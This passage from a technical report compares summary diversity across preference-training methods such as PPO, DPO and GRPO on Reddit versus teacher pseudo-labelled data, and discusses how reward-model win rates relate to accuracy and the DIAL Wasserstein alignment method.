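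### The cost in diversity

Pseudo-labelling made the summaries much more alike. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured the variety in their meaning as one minus the average cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| Training data | Fine-tuning only | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
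| Teacher's news summaries | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

PPO and GRPO kept more variety with the teacher's data, perhaps because they train on the language model's own responses and penalise moving too far from the starting model. But PPO's variety was already low with Reddit data, so it could not fall as far.

Less variation between summaries of one article may be harmless, and the pseudo-labelled summaries also contradicted one another less. Repetition across articles is a bigger problem. The DPO model's stock template probably came from the teacher, which used it in 10.5% of its summaries. If a reward model learned to reward the template, measuring its pairwise accuracy on more of the teacher's pairs would not reveal the mistake.

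### Comparing win rates with accuracy

The results broadly agree with the accuracy studies that reward models often remain useful in another language, and that examples from the target domain help more than similar examples from elsewhere. The sizes of the gains are not comparable, though, because a win rate depends on the opponent. Wu and colleagues used the language model before preference training as the opponent, while Karouzos and colleagues used a human-written response. Win rates also depend on the initial fine-tuning and the training algorithm, so the reward model may contribute little even to a large gain.

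DIAL is the only Wasserstein alignment method in this report that was tested for both reward model accuracy and use in reinforcement learning, but the two tests used different tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of four points on translated Reddit answers, while the reinforcement learning experiment used borderline safety requests. Wu and Choudhury did not report the adapted reward model's accuracy on the language model's new responses, which would have shown whether realignment corrected the scores used in training.
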